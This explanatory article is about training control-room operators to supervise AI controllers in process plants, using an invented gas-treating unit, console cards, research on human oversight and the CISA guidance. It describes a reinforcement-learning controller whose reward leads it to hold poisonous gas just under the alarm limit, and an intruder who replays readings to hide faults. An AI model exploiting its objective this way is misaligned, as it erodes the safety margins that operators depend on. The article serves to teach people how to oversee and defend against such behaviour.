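# Training control-room operators to supervise AI systems: recognising abnormal model behaviour and overriding automated decisions safely

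## What operators supervise when AI runs part of a plant

Control-room operators run refineries, chemical plants, power stations and electricity grids from a central room, mostly through screens. They watch the process, correct it when it deviates, and are responsible for its safety during their shift. Most of the AI systems now used in this work predict problems or recommend settings and leave the action to the operator, but some change the settings themselves. Operators then supervise the software as well as the process. They must notice when the software goes wrong and override it, which means rejecting or limiting its decision, or disconnecting the software.

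### The control room without AI

In an invented but typical gas-treating unit, raw natural gas enters the bottom of a tall column and rises through a falling stream of solvent. The gas contains hydrogen sulphide, which is poisonous and corrosive. The solvent contains amine, a chemical that binds the hydrogen sulphide, and the treated gas leaves at the top. The loaded solvent flows to a second column, the regenerator, where heat from steam drives off the hydrogen sulphide, and a pump returns the cleaned solvent to the first column. An analyser at the gas outlet measures the remaining hydrogen sulphide, which is normally 2 parts per million (ppm). The alarm is set at 3 ppm and the limit is 4 ppm.

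The flow of solvent and the flow of steam to the regenerator most affect whether the gas stays at 2 ppm. Raising either one cleans the gas further, up to a point, but uses more energy. The solvent takes time to travel round the circuit, so a cut in steam affects the reading at the outlet analyser only after a delay.

A control loop keeps each flow steady. A sensor measures the flow, a controller compares the reading with a setpoint (the value the operator has asked for), and the controller opens or closes a valve to shrink the difference. Then the cycle repeats, typically every second or faster. Most industrial loops use PID control, short for proportional-integral-derivative. If *e* is the setpoint minus the measurement, the controller's output *u* is

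*u* = *K*ₚ·*e* + *K*ᵢ·∫*e* d*t* + *K*d·(d*e*/d*t*)

The first term responds to the present error, the second to the accumulated error, and the third to how fast the error is changing. Engineers choose the three constants. An operator can follow a loop like this by eye, seeing, for example, that the valve is opening because the flow is below its setpoint.

The distributed control system, or DCS, is the network of computers that runs these loops and draws the operator's screens. A large plant has hundreds or thousands of loops. Through the DCS, an operator can change a setpoint, or switch a loop from automatic to manual and position the valve directly. The DCS also raises an alarm when a value leaves its normal range, and it can raise far too many. Hydrocarbon Processing's *Emerson helps Romania's largest refinery reduce control system alarms by over 95%* (2026) reports that the Petromidia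 refinery cut its alarms by that much with software from Emerson, an automation supplier. Presumably the refinery could remove so many only because most of them didn't require the operator to do anything useful.

The safety instrumented system backs up all of this. It has its own sensors, logic and valves, and it brings the plant to a safe state when a limit is crossed, whatever the DCS or the operator is doing. Plants also have interlocks, which are fixed rules that block or force particular actions, such as stopping a pump when its supply tank runs empty. These protections guard against the specific dangers their designers foresaw. A unit can run wastefully, or drift towards an alarm for hours, without tripping any of them, and in those cases the controllers and the operator have to correct it.

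### Systems that advise

An advisory aid forecasts, diagnoses or recommends, and the operator carries out the action. Honeywell, a large supplier of control systems, makes one called Experion Operations Assistant, which combines a site's records with live data. Automation World's *Honeywell Releases AI Industrial Operations Technology* (2026) reports that it uses language models (the technology behind chatbots) to warn operators of problems before they occur. The oil companies Chevron and TotalEnergies piloted it, and Honeywell put it on general sale in March (Honeywell, 2026).

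The TotalEnergies pilot ran at a refinery in Port Arthur, Texas, on a delayed coker, a unit that breaks down the heaviest residue of crude oil. Honeywell (2025) reported that the assistant had forecast five potential events there, on average 12 minutes before an alarm. The company's average across its pilots is lower, at 5 to 10 minutes. Control Global's *Honeywell AI pilot aids coker unit operations at TotalEnergies refinery*, whose source was a process control professional at the refinery, put the gain at 10 to 18 minutes for dips in pressure and added that the benefit came with caveats and extra tasks. Ten minutes is a useful head start, but Honeywell's announcement gave no count of false warnings or missed events, and without those numbers an operator cannot judge how far to trust the absence of a warning.

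Other aids recommend settings. On 9 November 2026 the German chemical company Evonik said that it had brought AI-based process models into live operation at Marl in Germany and Antwerp in Belgium. The models combine more than a million simulations that engineers ran beforehand with equations for the process's chemistry and heat, so they can propose operating conditions within seconds when the feedstock changes. Operators review the proposals before adjusting anything. Chemical Processing's *Evonik Applies AI Models to Live C4 Plant Operations* cites the company's own study, in which daily steam use at one distillation process fell by an average of 6% after operators got a dashboard based on such a model in late 2024. The study compared steam use before and after the change, so other changes at the plant could account for part of the fall.

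Grid control rooms are trying out language-model assistants too. In April 2026 the German research institute Fraunhofer IOSB-AST presented GridCompanion, which helps staff with their analyses and, according to VDE (2026), does not actively intervene in the grid. *NAE Generative AI for Grid Operations* (2025), from the US national laboratory NLR, describes eGridGPT, which couples a language model to a digital twin (a running simulation of the real network) and offers recommendations to operators. California's grid operator chose a more clerical task for its pilot, in which a language model helps staff check requests to take lines and generators out of service for maintenance (CAISO, *Exploring AI to support smarter grid management*).

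### Controllers that learn

A learned controller adjusts the process itself, and its behaviour comes from training on data or in simulation. To see what is new about that, it helps to compare it with the most capable of the older methods, model-predictive control. (Plant staff often say APC, for advanced process control, which usually means the same thing.)

Model-predictive control starts from an explicit model of the plant. Engineers commonly build it by moving one setting at a time and recording how the process responds. The controller then uses the model to predict the effect of many possible sequences of moves, and picks the sequence that minimises a cost such as

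Σ (*y* − *r*)² + λ·Σ (Δ*u*)²

where *y* is the predicted measurement at each future step, *r* its target, Δ*u* the size of each move, and λ a weight that discourages large moves. The sequence must also respect limits on valves, temperatures and so on. The controller makes only the first move, takes new measurements and calculates again, often once a minute. Unlike a PID loop it can juggle many settings at once, and an engineer can display the predicted path and ask why the plant is not following it.

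Reinforcement learning, the method behind the best-documented learned controllers, puts most of the calculation before the controller ever reaches the plant. In a simulator, a learning algorithm reads the state of the process, tries an action and receives a reward, a number that scores the result. Over very many trials it adjusts a policy, which is a rule for turning measurements into actions, so as to raise the expected total

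*r*₀ + γ·*r*₁ + γ²·*r*₂ + …

where each *r* is the reward at one step and γ, a number between 0 and 1, makes later rewards count for less. Once trained, the policy takes in measurements and puts out an action. It need not produce a predicted path that an operator could compare with events, and there are no three constants to look up.

The system's behaviour therefore depends heavily on how designers define the reward. For the gas-treating unit, the reward might subtract the cost of steam and pumping, plus a penalty whenever the gas goes above 3 ppm. If the penalty is too small, the highest-scoring policy will save steam by running the gas close to the alarm limit, even though every component is working as designed. Takamitsu Matsubara of the Nara Institute of Science and Technology, which developed one such algorithm with the Japanese automation company Yokogawa, calls reward design the key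 to reinforcement learning.

That algorithm, Factorial Kernel Dynamic Policy Programming (FKDPP), has run a distillation column at ENEOS Materials, a Japanese synthetic rubber maker, since 2022. The column purifies butadiene, a raw material for rubber. Operators used to adjust two valves about every 15 minutes to keep the liquid level steady while recovering as much waste heat as possible. ENEOS chose this column because neither PID nor APC had fully solved the problem. ENEOS manager Yoshiro Sakura told a Yokogawa conference that the company did not want to replace conventional control where it already worked well, according to Control Global's *How ENEOS put reinforcement learning in control of a chemical plant*, an article Yokogawa sponsored.

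Engineers introduced the controller slowly. They built a simulator from plant data, trained the controller in it, and went back to training whenever they found its behaviour hard to explain. For the next six months, operators reviewed its recommendations and entered the ones they accepted into the DCS by hand. After that, the controller acted directly, within rule-based limits. The existing alarms and interlocks stayed active, and operators could stop the controller and return to conventional control. In the first long test, from 17 January to 21 February 2022, it ran for 840 hours without anyone taking over.

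ENEOS formally adopted the system in March 2023, when Yokogawa (2023) reported that it used 40% less steam than manual control. That figure comes from a column that automatic control had failed to manage, so it gives no reason to expect a similar saving over a well-tuned model-predictive controller elsewhere. The operating record is harder to discount. The system has run for more than four years, through winters, summers and maintenance shutdowns, without problems related to the model, according to ENEOS.

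Yokogawa's installation at Aramco's Fadhili gas plant in Saudi Arabia is closer to the gas-treating example. Several FKDPP agents, which are learned controllers, work together to directly control the removal of acid gases such as hydrogen sulphide. Yokogawa again trained them in a simulator, introduced them in three phases and connected them to the plant's existing control system to keep its safety functions. In October 2025, while the evaluation was still under way, Yokogawa (2025) reported initial results of 10% to 15% less amine and steam use, about 5% less electricity use and a "significant decrease in operator manual intervention".

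The Fadhili agents learned in a simulator, which is a model of the plant. The trade article *AI agency*, in Engineer Live, nevertheless contrasts such agents with PID and model-predictive control on the ground that they need no predefined model and can adapt to scenarios outside their training. The comparison on training does not apply to a PID loop, which is not trained. Yokogawa's definition of its own product is more guarded: the AI can handle situations it has not met before "to a certain extent". How far this ability goes is a practical question for the operator. The conditions that training and testing covered make up the controller's operating envelope, and good results inside it are weak evidence about behaviour beyond it.

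The US company Imubit had more than 90 closed-loop AI applications in industrial plants by 2024, according to the company's announcement in Hydrocarbon Processing, *Imubit launches closed loop AI optimization solution powered by reinforcement learning* (2024). In a closed-loop application, the software sends its output to the control system with no person in between. At a refinery of the company Big West, an Imubit optimiser controls a debutaniser, a column that separates butane and lighter gases from heavier liquids, through two main settings. While engineers were building the model, senior operators checked its predictions and attended training sessions, according to an article in PTQ's *Q3 2025 Issue* (2025). Systems like this often leave the PID loops in place and send them new setpoints. The agents described in PTQ's *Catalysis 2026 Issue* (2026) do this every few minutes.

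### From advice to action

An AI system can go from advising operators to acting on its own while it is in service. Swissgrid, which runs Switzerland's transmission grid, first gave its operators an AI tool that recommended when to buy control energy, the short-notice power that keeps generation and consumption in balance. The operators were sceptical, and too busy to use it much. *Artificial intelligence in grid operations*, by Steiner, who works for Swissgrid, reports that the company brought interns into the control centre to raise the usage rate, and then turned the tool into an autopilot between January and May 2025. It now selects the cheapest offers and activates them automatically, and operators regularly check the results. Steiner does not explain how the AI works, so it is unclear whether it counts as a learned controller. Either way, a wrong choice that once needed an operator's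 agreement now takes effect unless someone stops it.

Honeywell (2026) introduced Experion Cognition in June after a live proof of concept at a petrochemical complex in Abu Dhabi. The system makes recommendations and also takes automated decisions on the operator's behalf. Honeywell expects it to widen each operator's responsibilities and let less experienced staff run plants as a veteran would. Failures would then be harder to handle, because the person who has to catch them would have less experience and more equipment to watch. Evonik is also working on sending its models' results to the control system automatically. Gerhard Koch, a vice president at Siemens Energy, wrote in POWER Magazine that full autonomy remains a long-term vision, even for a Norwegian offshore project whose owner wants to start up its platforms at the press of one button.

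US nuclear power stations have adopted AI quickly but kept it away from the controls. AI tools have been offered to nearly all of the country's 94 reactors this year and accepted at most of them, according to IT之家's *美国核反应堆开始陆续接入 AI*, a Chinese summary of reporting by IEEE Spectrum. The tools mostly deal with documents. In August 2026 the Californian company Atomic Canyon launched NIVA, a virtual assistant that searches regulations, plant records and past operating experience, and a troubleshooting tool is in development, according to Axios' *The nuclear industry has a new AI tool* (2026). Atomic Canyon's chief executive, Trey Lauderdale, does not expect AI to make operating decisions in the short or the long term. In 2025, guidance from the International Atomic Energy Agency similarly treated AI strictly as an aid under human control, according to Techniques de l'Ingénieur's *L’AIEA envisage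 d’accroître l’efficacité des centrales avec l’IA*.

This could change first at research reactors. In July 2026, engineers at Purdue University adjusted a reactor's power remotely and automatically in real time. *Purdue Nuclear Reactor Test Demonstrates Remote, Automated Power Control* (Patel, 2026) reports this as a first for the United States. The reactor is used for experiments and generates no electricity. Idaho National Laboratory and the chipmaker Nvidia plan to demonstrate an AI-driven autonomous reactor, according to POWER Magazine's *Nuclear Power Direct* (2026).

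### The operator's new position

Suppose the gas-treating unit gets a learned controller. Every few minutes it sends new setpoints for solvent flow and regenerator steam, and the two PID loops carry them out. The alarm stays at 3 ppm, and the safety instrumented system remains separate. The operator, who used to choose both setpoints, now watches them change and on most shifts has no reason to adjust either.

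Operators in that position can develop what human-factors researchers call automation bias, the tendency to rely on automated output instead of seeking and weighing evidence themselves. For example, an operator may take a steady steam setting as proof that the gas is clean. Complacency means checking an automated function less than its possible failures require, which is easy to do after months at 2 ppm. Skill fade is the loss of an ability through lack of practice. ENEOS operators had adjusted their two valves about every 15 minutes, so the 35-day test alone removed about 3,360 rounds of practice.

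## What an operator must know about each AI system in the unit

An operator who starts a shift at the gas-treating unit takes over a controller that has been moving two setpoints all night. The operator needs about a dozen facts to supervise it, which fit on one page beside the console. One is the fallback, meaning the non-AI way of running the unit after an override, such as conventional control, manual control or shutdown. Another is the independent check, meaning a comparison with evidence that does not pass through the AI system or share its inputs.

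### The console card

The card below is an invented example for the gas-treating controller. Solvent flow is in cubic metres per hour (m³/h) and steam is in tonnes per hour (t/h). The last column, which would not appear on a real card, gives a wrong decision that an operator might make without the entry.

| Item | Entry | Wrong decision without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | 3.2, in service since 14 October | Relying on habits learned with version 3.1 |
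| Mode (fill in each shift) | Controlling / advising / off | Waiting for the controller to correct a rise in hydrogen sulphide when it is only advising |
| Reads | Feed gas flow and hydrogen sulphide content; solvent flow and temperature; steam flow; outlet analyser. Not the column's pressure drop or laboratory results | Assuming that the controller has allowed for weak solvent, which only the laboratory has measured |
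| Changes | Both setpoints, every 5 minutes, by at most 2 m³/h of solvent and 0.25 t/h of steam | Leaving it unwatched for an hour, in which it can cut steam by 3 t/h |
| Delay | Outlet gas responds to a steam change after about 30 minutes | Taking a steady 2 ppm as proof that the latest steam cut did no harm |
| Objective | Lowest steam and pumping cost, with a penalty above 3 ppm | Taking falling steam as a sign that the gas is cleaner than necessary |
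| Limits | Solvent 80–120 m³/h, steam 9–14 t/h | Treating every setting inside the limits as safe |
| Operating envelope | Feed at 60–100% of design flow, with 0.5–1.5% hydrogen sulphide; solvent 40–50% amine | Leaving it in control when the feed changes to gas that nobody tested it on |
| Known failures | Outlet analyser frozen or under calibration; solvent foaming; first two hours after a restart (new in 3.2). In each case, go to fallback | Letting a technician calibrate the analyser while the controller cuts steam on a dead reading |
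| Independent check | Second analyser on the export pipeline; laboratory sample | Checking the controller against the same analyser that feeds it |
| Fallback | PID control of both flows, at 110 m³/h and 12.5 t/h | Switching the controller off but keeping its last, faulty setpoints |
| Authority and contacts | The operator may switch it off without asking, then calls the shift supervisor and the duty control engineer | Losing time in search of permission |

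The controller's limits are easy to confuse with its operating envelope. The DCS enforces the limits, which restrict the controller's moves. The envelope is the range of plant conditions in which the controller has been tested, and nothing on the screen changes when the plant leaves it unless engineers have programmed an alarm. For example, if a new well brings in gas with 2% hydrogen sulphide, the controller will keep producing setpoints inside its limits, though nobody has tested whether those setpoints clean such gas.

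Knowing the controller's objective helps the operator interpret moves that look odd. For example, the reward may favour holding the gas at 2.9 ppm on very little steam, since the penalty starts only at 3 ppm. An operator who knows this can decide that 2.9 ppm is too close to the alarm and raise the steam, whereas one who doesn't may assume that the controller's choice reflects some evidence of safety.

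People who oversee AI ask for the information in the last entry. *Design Considerations for Human Oversight of AI* (Faas, Kerstan and colleagues, 2025) reports workshops in which four groups from psychology and computer science had 20 minutes to check an AI system's marking of 82 student answers. Participants often tried to check every answer, and found this ineffective and frustrating. They wanted a clear account of their role and responsibilities, and some insight into what the system did well and badly. Nobody's safety depended on the marking, so an operator with gas at 3 ppm and rising has more need to know in advance who may do what.

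### How much theory is useful

The card contains nothing about neural networks, and an experiment by Kieras and Bovair (1983) suggests that operators lose little by this. In *The Role of a Mental Model in Learning to Operate a Device*, they taught 40 people ten procedures for operating a small panel of switches and lights, eight of them for malfunctions. Half learned the procedures by rote. The other half first studied a diagram of the device, which the experimenters presented as a weapon on the starship from *Star Trek*. In the diagram, power flowed through a booster into two accumulators, either of which could fire the weapon.

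People who had seen the diagram learned the procedures faster, remembered them better a week later and carried them out faster, with a typical improvement of 20%. They were also far more likely to find shortcuts. In a second experiment, participants had to work out the procedures for themselves while thinking aloud. Both groups succeeded, but those with the diagram reasoned their way to the answer in nearly the minimum time, while the others mostly used trial and error.

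The fictional diagram helped because it showed what was connected to what, so a person could infer the next step. It didn't explain how a booster or an accumulator works, and Kieras and Bovair concluded that the depth of such knowledge matters much less than its relevance to the task. For the gas-treating controller, the equivalent diagram runs from the sensors to the controller, then to the two setpoints, the PID loops and the valves. An operator who knows that path can infer that a frozen outlet analyser gives the controller false readings but leaves the flow loops working, and that the loops will still run after the controller is off. Knowing how many layers the network has doesn't help an operator make such inferences. The panel in the experiment followed a few fixed rules, even when parts of it malfunctioned, and the diagram showed them all. The experiment is therefore better evidence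 for teaching the connections around a learned controller than for teaching anything about the policy inside it.

Training courses tend to drift towards theory. Shepherd (1992), in *Training Process Control Skills*, wrote that this happens in the process industries because instructors can easily produce material by simplifying the physics and chemistry behind the plant's design, and because a block of classroom lessons is easy to schedule. Shepherd preferred to teach knowledge in small pieces, each followed by practice. In the fault-finding course that the paper describes, trainees learn five to ten rules of thumb, such as locating where on the plant the disturbance began and checking whether that area is under proper control. They practise with each rule before they get the next, and Shepherd reported that people who work this way can diagnose faults they have never seen before.

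A trainee can learn to see whether a PID loop is working, but the rule about proper control is harder to apply to a learned controller. If a learned controller raises steam while the gas is clean, it may be responding correctly to sourer feed, or it may be malfunctioning. To tell which, the operator needs to know the controller's objective and inputs. It therefore seems worth teaching operators the basic idea of reinforcement learning, in which a controller practises in a simulator to improve a score that its designers chose. The mathematics of the learning algorithm can be left to the control engineers.

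### Teaching when the system fails

Operators may not discover a system's weaknesses just by working with it. In the experiments in *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023), participants tended to overestimate AI agents relative to themselves. They also expected an agent that was good at one thing to be good at others, even after they had seen evidence to the contrary. An operator who has watched a controller do well for months on steady feed may likewise expect it to cope with a restart.

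Telling people about an AI's weaknesses helps, within limits. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration with Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera, Perer and Hong (2023) gave 225 online workers one of three classification tasks: spotting fake hotel reviews, labelling satellite images or identifying birds. Some worked alone, and others saw the answers of a simulated AI that was supposedly 90% accurate. A third group saw those answers and, whenever an item belonged to a type on which the AI did badly, a note giving its accuracy on that type.

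Workers who got the notes did better than those who worked alone on reviews and birds, but not on satellite images, where people managed about 90% without help. Their overall lead over workers who saw the AI's answers without notes was not statistically significant. The benefit was clearest for two similar woodpeckers, where people who saw only the AI's answers did worse than people with no AI, and adding the notes removed the loss. With fake reviews, the notes made no difference on the items they described, probably because the workers knew that the AI was unreliable but couldn't tell what the right answer was. Each known failure on the console card therefore comes with an action, because a warning such as "Unreliable when the solvent foams" would not tell the operator what to do.

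Knowing a failure condition can also let people avoid it. *Brittle AI, Causal Confusion, and Bad Mental Models* (2021) describes a user study in which participants played a combat game beside an AI that researchers had rigged to stop fighting in particular situations, such as when an enemy stood in one corner of the map and the player had an odd number of marines. Participants who understood this condition could lure the enemy out of the corner. Similarly, an operator who knows that a controller fails during analyser calibration can postpone the calibration until the controller is off.

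A card has room for only a few failure conditions, so somebody has to choose. Stringham, Hashemi Chaleshtori and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching People LLM's Errors and Getting it Right*, proposed two measures:

coverage = errors that fit the pattern ÷ all errors

error ratio = errors that fit the pattern ÷ correct results that fit the pattern

Suppose the gas-treating controller performs badly in 40 of 1,000 simulated hours. The solvent foams in 60 of the hours, and 24 of those are bad. Foaming has a coverage of 24/40, or 60%, and an error ratio of 24/36, or 0.67. The night shift might include 20 of the bad hours, a coverage of 50%, but also 480 good ones, an error ratio of 0.04. Operators would soon learn to ignore a warning about nights. Stringham and colleagues used a threshold of 0.5 for the error ratio and accepted that dangerous work may call for a lower one. A single failure that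 could release poisonous gas deserves to be listed whatever its ratio.

In one study, 20 people, doctoral students in language technology and their friends, took a lesson on the weaknesses of the language model GPT-3.5. Before and after the lesson, they decided whether to rely on the model for each of the same 20 exam-style questions. Eighteen of them made better decisions after the lesson. Everyone took the lesson and saw the same questions twice, so familiarity may explain part of the gain. On some subjects people did much worse. Their accuracy on questions about moral scenarios fell from 64% to 12%, apparently because they matched questions to warnings that did not apply. Each condition on a console card should therefore be something the operator can read off a display, such as a pressure drop above a stated value, rather than a vague description such as "unusual feed".

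An earlier study by Mozannar and colleagues found that lessons of this kind did not improve people's final answers when a language model assisted them. Stringham and colleagues point out that someone may correctly distrust the model and still be unable to solve the problem. Likewise, an operator may spot a bad setpoint but no longer be able to choose a good one. None of these experiments directly compared lessons on failures with lessons on how the algorithm works, and none involved plant operators. The case for teaching failures first is that operators learn from them when to act, which they seldom learn from a description of the algorithm.

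### Explanations as a training aid

Another approach is to use software to explain the controller's moves. *Trustworthy and Explainable Deep Reinforcement Learning for Safe and Energy-Efficient Process Control* (2025) combines three techniques for a learned controller of industrial compressed air. Engineers check whether the controller responds plausibly to chosen plant states, calculate how strongly each output reacts to a small change in each input, and use a method called SHAP to calculate how much each input contributed to an output. Tests like these could supply entries for the console card before the controller goes into service.

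Explanations of a controller's output are harder to use during a shift. *Explainable Control Framework (XCF) based on Fuzzy Model-Agnostic Explanation* (2026) points out that general-purpose explanation methods mostly explain one output from one set of inputs, whereas a controller's output changes the plant and so changes the controller's next inputs. The explanation "steam fell because the outlet reading was low" can be accurate and still omit that the reading was low because of the steam flow half an hour earlier. The paper's proposed remedy includes language-model agents that turn if-then rules about the controller into plain reports and answer the user's questions. The operator would then have to supervise a second AI system with its own failure conditions.

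Explanations do not reliably help people catch an AI's errors either. Cabrera and colleagues cite studies in which explanations made people rely more on an AI whether it was right or wrong, and another in which a more transparent model overloaded people with information, so they detected fewer of its mistakes. Explanations seem more useful in the simulator, where trainees have time to examine them. An instructor can freeze the exercise, ask the trainee to predict the controller's next move, and then show the explanation. A wrong prediction reveals a gap in the trainee's understanding, and an implausible explanation lets the trainee practise questioning what the system presents.

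### The guidance from CISA and its partners

Government agencies share the doubt about explanations. On 3 December 2025 the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) and eight partner agencies, from seven countries in all and including the FBI and Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, published *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology*. Operational technology means the computers that monitor and control physical equipment. The document encourages companies to explore explanation tools but calls it an open question whether the techniques are adequate for such settings. It still advises operators to ask for clear documentation of how an AI system reaches its outputs. The two positions are compatible if operators treat an explanation as one more thing to check.

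The guidance lists ten risks in a table. Four of them, cybersecurity, regulatory compliance, interoperability and added complexity, mainly concern engineers and managers. The other six directly affect what the operator needs to know.

| Risk | Consequence | What the operator needs |
|---|---|---|
| Poor data quality | Lower safety and availability | The list of inputs, and which are out of service |
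| Drift, a loss of accuracy as the plant or its data move away from the training conditions | Lost production, lower safety | The operating envelope and version |
| Lack of explainability | Slower diagnosis and recovery | The objective and known failures |
| False alarms | Distraction, needless shutdowns, human error | The rate of false warnings |
| Dependency on AI | Missed safety information, lost manual skill | An independent check and a practised fallback |
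| Unreliable or invented output | Unsafe conditions, equipment damage | The decisions for which the system is unsuitable |

The agencies recommend teaching operators enough about AI to interpret and validate its outputs, and to know what to do when an output is invalid. They suggest checking outputs against other sensors, such as vibration, temperature or voltage readings, and against human senses. Relying on the senses needs care in the gas-treating unit, because hydrogen sulphide deadens the sense of smell. The agencies also want written procedures for AI-related operations and incidents. In *Building The Augmented Operator*, a trade column from July 2026, Newton similarly urges water utility managers to prepare operators to question model outputs.

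CISA and its partners also want companies to know how an AI system's false positives compare with the base rate of real events. Suppose an advisory aid checks for upsets every hour. In 1,000 hours, ten precede an upset, and the aid warns in nine of them. It also warns falsely in 2% of the other 990 hours, about 20 times. Only 9 of its 29 warnings, or 31%, are real. An operator who expects most warnings to be right may get irritated and switch the aid off, and one who has heard only about the nine successes may take the absence of a warning as proof that all is well. An advisory aid's card should therefore list both the share of upsets it catches and the share of its warnings that are real.

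The agencies warn most firmly about language models, which can produce plausible but false information. They write that such systems "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions", though they accept AI as a support for operators' decisions. Honeywell's assistant, which uses language models, could therefore give an operator a reason to look at a column sooner, but under this guidance it should not decide whether the operator may bypass an interlock. The guidance is voluntary and does not change existing legal obligations.

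### Handover and change notices

Parts of the card go out of date within hours. At handover, the outgoing operator should pass on the controller's mode, any override during the shift and the reason for it, any input that is out of service, and how close the plant is to the edge of its operating envelope. Suppose the night operator switches the controller to advising mode during a pump repair and forgets to mention it. The day operator sees new setpoints appear every five minutes, as usual, and assumes that they take effect. When the feed turns sourer, the recommended setpoints rise but the flows don't change. The two operators can prevent this by reading the mode from the live screen together, because the card or the outgoing operator's memory may be wrong.

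*A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (Bansal, Nushi and colleagues, 2019) used a game to demonstrate a less obvious problem caused by retraining. Online workers saw a series of objects, and an AI judged whether each was defective. Accepting the AI's answer earned 4 cents if it was right and lost 16 cents if it was wrong. Workers could instead use a perfect but costly check, which earned nothing. The AI was right 80% of the time, so accepting every answer also earned nothing on average. To make money, workers had to learn which objects the AI got wrong, such as blue squares.

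Halfway through the 150 rounds, the AI's accuracy rose to 85%. When the new version made no new kinds of error, the teams did better. When it did make new kinds, they did worse than teams whose AI had never improved, because the workers had to learn its weaknesses again. The researchers measure this with a compatibility score:

*C* = cases that both versions get right ÷ cases that the old version got right

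Suppose version 3.1 of the gas-treating controller handled 170 of 200 test scenarios correctly, and version 3.2 handles 185, including 160 of those 170. *C*, the share of the 170 that version 3.2 still handles correctly, is 160/170, or 0.94. The new version is better overall, but it fails in ten scenarios where operators have learned to trust the controller. *C* can be much lower. In one of the researchers' tests on hospital data, a model retrained on 5,000 cases instead of 200 made better predictions overall but was right on only 40% of the cases its predecessor had got right.

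Operators most need an update notice to tell them about new weaknesses, so "improved accuracy" is not enough. A notice for version 3.2 might read: "From 14 October. Uses less steam in hot weather. New weakness: cuts steam too early after a restart, so stay in fallback for the first two hours. Version 3.1 did not do this." Operators should get the notice before their first shift with the new version and practise handling the new weakness in the simulator, if there is one. CISA and its partners also advise buyers to have vendors disclose any sign that a product can give improper advice or take inappropriate action. These disclosures should reach control-room operators as well as the engineering office.

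Software updates need the same treatment even when nobody has retrained the model, since a new DCS release might rescale a signal or reset a limit. Plant modifications are easier to miss because the controller stays the same. If the site switches to a different amine, the card will still show version 3.2, even though that version was tested only on the old solvent. The controller should stay off until engineers have tested it on the new solvent and rewritten the operating envelope and the list of known failures.

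## Recognising abnormal model behaviour

A console card can list a controller's known failures, but the operator still has to recognise them on a screen where most values look normal. In the gas-treating unit, the hydrogen sulphide in the treated gas, which is the obvious value to watch, is often the last to show a problem because the controller is designed to keep it steady.

### How a controller hides a fault

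Suppose the heat exchanger that warms the solvent on its way to the regenerator slowly fouls. The solvent arrives colder, so cleaning it takes more steam. Whenever the outlet gas reading starts to rise, the learned controller adds steam and brings it back to 2 ppm. Over three weeks the steam flow climbs from 11 t/h to its upper limit of 14 t/h, while the gas reading hardly changes. Then the feed turns a little sourer, the controller has no more steam to add, and the reading passes 3 ppm that afternoon. The fault was visible in the steam trend for three weeks, but an operator who watched only the gas reading would have had no warning.

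Any feedback controller, including a PID loop, can hide a fault like this. Hartung, Muraleedharan and colleagues (2026) explain in *Beyond Tennessee Eastman* that controllers suppress deviations in the values they control and shift the effect into the flows and heating they adjust, so faults often show there first. A learned controller changes several settings at once in response to the feed, so a rise in steam use has many possible harmless causes and is harder to recognise as a sign of a fault. Comparing today's steam use with that of an earlier day when the feed was similar helps operators judge whether the rise is abnormal.

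In *Early warning signals for loss of control*, van Beers, Scheffer and colleagues (2025) flew a small drone 247 times with up to 15% damage to a propeller blade. With 10% damage it flew almost exactly as it had with none, but with 15% it occasionally went out of control in demanding conditions. The rotor speeds, which the controller constantly adjusted, showed warning signs. The researchers measured the speeds' lag-1 autocorrelation, which is how closely each reading resembles the one before. It rises near instability because the system recovers more slowly from small disturbances.

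Values from flights with 15% damage were higher than values from undamaged flights 76% of the time, but with 10% damage this fell to 59%. If damage made no difference, the figure would be 50%. The measure is therefore good enough for engineers to review as a trend, but too weak to trigger an alarm from a single value. It also doesn't identify the cause of the problem or show how close the aircraft is to loss of control.

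### Wrong or missing data

A sensor can freeze when its sample line blocks or its electronics hang. Suppose the outlet analyser freezes at 2.0 ppm while the steam is at 12 t/h. The controller's training rewarded it for saving steam, and its inputs now show no reason to stop cutting, so it can reach the lower limit of 9 t/h within an hour. A perfectly flat line is suspicious because a healthy analyser shows a little noise, and it is more suspicious if it stays flat for more than 30 minutes after a large steam cut. Operators can miss this because the screen appears to show an unusually efficient shift. The pipeline analyser or a laboratory sample can confirm whether the reading is correct.

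A faulty sensor is harder to spot when its reading is wrong but still changes. If the analyser reads 1 ppm low, the controller will hold the gas at 3 ppm while the screen shows 2 ppm. The operator may see only that the unit needs less steam than usual, which could equally mean cleaner feed. Again, the operator can tell the two apart by checking the pipeline analyser. A false reading can also make a controller cause harm. *SoK* (2025), a review of sensor vulnerabilities, gives the example of a stabiliser that receives faulty motion readings, overcorrects, and shakes the equipment it should be steadying.

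If the link between the controller's computer and the DCS fails, the setpoints may stay where they were. This looks like a frozen sensor or a controller holding a good setting. Counting the flat lines helps to tell them apart, because a frozen analyser flattens one line, whereas a lost link stops both setpoints or freezes every input at once. Engineers can make the failure obvious with a heartbeat, a counter that the controller's computer increases every cycle. If the counter stops, the DCS can raise an alarm and put the unit on fallback.

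An intruder can also hide a fault on purpose by replaying an earlier stretch of normal readings to the control room. Unlike with a lost link, the lines on the screen keep moving, so the plant appears to be operating normally. *Dual Detection Framework for Faults and Integrity Attacks in Cyber-Physical Control Systems* (2025) warns that replayed data can mask real faults as well as the attack, particularly when the plant is running steadily, and suggests adding active checks. For example, the operator could raise the solvent setpoint by 2 m³/h, if the procedure allows it, and ask a colleague in the field to read the local flow gauge. Replayed readings would not respond to the change. If the screen and the gauge disagree, the operator should call the site's cybersecurity staff as well as an instrument technician.

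### Poor decisions from good data

When the controller is running outside its operating envelope, an operator can mistake its untested setpoints for a skilful response to difficult feed. The operator can check for this by comparing the feed flow, the feed's hydrogen sulphide content and the solvent strength with the values on the card.

An envelope can also cover less visible conditions, such as sensor noise, delay and drift. In *DEPLOY-RL*, Jang, Baek and colleagues (2026) stress-test a trained controller in simulation over stated ranges of all three. Their method then approves the controller, rejects it, or abstains and leaves conventional control in charge. They tried it on a simulated paper mill and on the Tennessee Eastman process, a simulated chemical plant often used for comparisons. Of the controllers it approved, 4.4% turned out to be unsafe, compared with 8.6% for the best rival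 method. The approval covers only the stated ranges, so if the real delay is longer than any in the tests, the operator is again relying on a controller that has not been tested for the conditions it faces.

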